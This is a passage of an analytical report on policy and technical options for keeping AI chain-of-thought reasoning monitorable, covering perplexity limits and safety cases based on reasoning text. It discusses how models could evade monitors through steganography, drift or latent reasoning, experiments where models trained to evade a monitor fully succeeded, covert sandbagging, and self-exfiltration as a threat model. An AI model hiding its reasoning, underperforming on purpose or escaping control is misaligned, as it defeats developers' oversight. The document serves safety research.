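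A restriction could impose a "monitorability tax", the term *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), uses for the overall cost to a developer of keeping its models monitorable. Everyone might benefit if all developers accepted this tax, but each might refuse for fear of losing to competitors. The larger the tax, the stronger the agreement or law has to be. For continuous thoughts, the tax is probably small today, since they don't yet outperform written reasoning in large models (section 3). A ban would therefore be easier to agree on now than after someone had made the technique work. For looping, the tax could already be larger, if Astra gained much from looping.

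Some people thought the objections to Astra's architecture were misplaced. One researcher compared looping to stacking more layers, which developers have always done. A ban on all recurrence would forbid a looped model while allowing an ordinary one of about the same depth (section 4). This is a good argument against banning a technique by name, but a limit on depth would treat the two models alike.

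A more serious difficulty is that models can get better at unwritten reasoning without becoming deeper. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), OpenAI found that some architectural changes improve reasoning without a chain of thought, but that lower perplexity in the base model (the model before any reasoning training) improves it too. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts the next token. In the LessWrong post *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026), draganover collects further evidence that lower perplexity goes with better unwritten reasoning, and wants every leading company to publish the relationship for its own models.

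A depth limit is therefore not enough, but it would still rule out the sudden thousandfold increase that continuous thoughts could bring. Better pretraining seems more likely to cause a gradual loss, which regular testing has a better chance of catching.

Joshua Achiam of OpenAI rejected the aim of keeping reasoning readable because he considers it too fragile a basis for long-term safety. Yo Shavit of the OpenAI Foundation replied that a safeguard's eventual failure is no reason to break it while it is still useful and has no replacement. Both could be right, because a company can protect readable text now without planning to depend on it forever, provided it also funds research on alternatives.

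### Using perplexity to decide when to stop

In November, Pachocki proposed a limit based on perplexity itself. His essay, OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, gives the company's figures for log-perplexity, which is

log-perplexity = −average of log P(the token that actually comes next)

GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, while OpenAI's recent models score below 0.8. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability a model gave the correct token rose from 37 per cent to 40 per cent, and then to more than 45 per cent. Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits that nobody crosses until their ability to understand and monitor models reaches a certain milestone.

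Mint's *Explained* lists some weaknesses that Pachocki acknowledges. Companies use different test data, for example, and chain-of-thought reasoning makes models far more capable without lowering perplexity. For the same reason, a perplexity score from pretraining wouldn't reveal drift during later reinforcement learning or continuous thoughts that a company added afterwards. Developers could use the score to decide when to stop and check monitorability, but they would still need a way to check it. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), citing Reuters, notes that Pachocki doesn't specify the milestone, how to measure it, or who would verify it.

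### A safety case built on reasoning text

A safety case can combine several kinds of evidence, so it doesn't need one number for everything. In *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring*, Julian Schulz (2025) explains how written reasoning could support one. The simplest safety case is that a model isn't capable of causing a catastrophe. As models improve, developers may no longer be able to say that. Schulz replaces it with two narrower claims:

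1. Without its chain of thought, the model can't carry out the dangerous task.
2. If it uses its chain of thought for the task, a monitor will detect the relevant reasoning.

Suppose the danger is that a model copies itself off the company's servers. Testers first check whether it can do this without writing any reasoning. If it can't, it has to plan in writing, and a monitor can stop it when the plan appears. The text can be partly unfaithful, leaving things out or adding irrelevant reasoning, as long as the model can't plan the escape without the monitor noticing.

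Schulz discusses two threats to the second claim: neuralese and reasoning encoded in the text. Schulz divides encoded reasoning into linguistic drift, steganography (hiding a message in ordinary-looking text) and alien reasoning, whose steps are foreign to people.

The effect of a latent architecture depends on whether continuous thoughts count as part of the chain of thought. If they do, the second claim fails because the monitor can't read them. If they count as internal computation, testers should leave them on when checking the first claim, and a capable model may then fail that check. Treating latent reasoning as internal computation is safer for looped models too, since switching off the loops would test a weaker model than the one people will use.

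| Change in the model | Can it do the task without written reasoning? | Would a monitor detect the written reasoning? |
|---|---|---|
| Linguistic drift | No change | Not if the monitor can't follow the words |
| Steganography | No change | Probably not, and the text looks normal |
| Alien reasoning | No change | Not if the monitor can't follow the steps |
| A few extra loops | More likely, so testers must check again | Yes, for what the model still needs to write |
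| Continuous thoughts, counted as internal | Much more likely | Only for what it still needs to write |
| Better pretraining | More likely | Yes, for what it still needs to write |

The claim that a model needs to write text to do a task can therefore still hold when its text drifts. If a model with garbled text can't copy itself without writing, the company could stop it when passages become unreadable. A model with capable continuous thoughts might need no text to copy itself, in which case stopping it when its text looks strange wouldn't help.

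Both claims are hard to test. Blocking the chain of thought isn't enough to test the first, because a model can reason in its reply to the user instead. Testers can also underestimate a model, for instance by not giving it filler tokens that would help it, and the model might do badly on purpose. The Astra system card warns that OpenAI probably couldn't reliably catch the model if it tried to underperform covertly. That weakens any claim about what Astra can't do.

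To test the second claim, Schulz recommends earlier experiments in which researchers gave models increasing help in hiding their reasoning. The researchers explained the monitor, suggested strategies, provided private space to plan, and finally used reinforcement learning to train the models to evade the monitor. With enough of that training, the models evaded it completely. A developer therefore has to judge whether normal training applied anywhere near that much pressure, which Schulz calls an open problem. The standard also depends on how the developer uses monitoring. If the monitor has to stop a model in everyday use, the model must fail to evade it whatever prompt it receives. If the developer uses monitoring only to examine the model before release, the developer can control what the model has read about evasion.

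### What developers have promised

OpenAI's promises mostly concern the outcome, which is whether its models can be monitored, so they could cover both routes without naming either. In the Astra system card, the company says it will not let monitoring degrade further beyond an unspecified limit unless it has new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to new situations.

At the end of September, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines cover alignment training, containment and monitoring, and advise developers not to show a model's reasoning to automated graders (section 7). The article doesn't mention drift or architecture. The guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, and OpenAI describes safety cases as an aspiration.

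OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it evaluates monitorability during training and before deployment. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman went further on 30 November. Their post, *People must remain in control of the future*, proposes requiring developers to meet criteria focused on monitorability before they pass a first capability threshold. The post mentions neither drift nor architecture. OpenAI's study of the model lifecycle examines architecture and reinforcement learning and calls monitorability a core pillar of the company's safety cases, but it doesn't set limits on architecture or reinforcement learning.

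For Google DeepMind and Anthropic, the clearest statement that names both threats is the 2025 paper by Korbak and colleagues, which recommends that developers consider how their decisions affect monitorability. The companies' researchers signed as individuals, so the paper doesn't commit their employers to anything. Google DeepMind's researchers have also published depth figures for several Gemma models, which shows that a company can report such numbers but doesn't commit Google DeepMind to reporting them for future models.

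Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a standards body by early 2027, according to thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, and they may be able to agree on a common rule there. If the body requires a monitorability score, it will have to decide who supplies the monitor, because a company's own model may understand jargon that an outside monitor would not.
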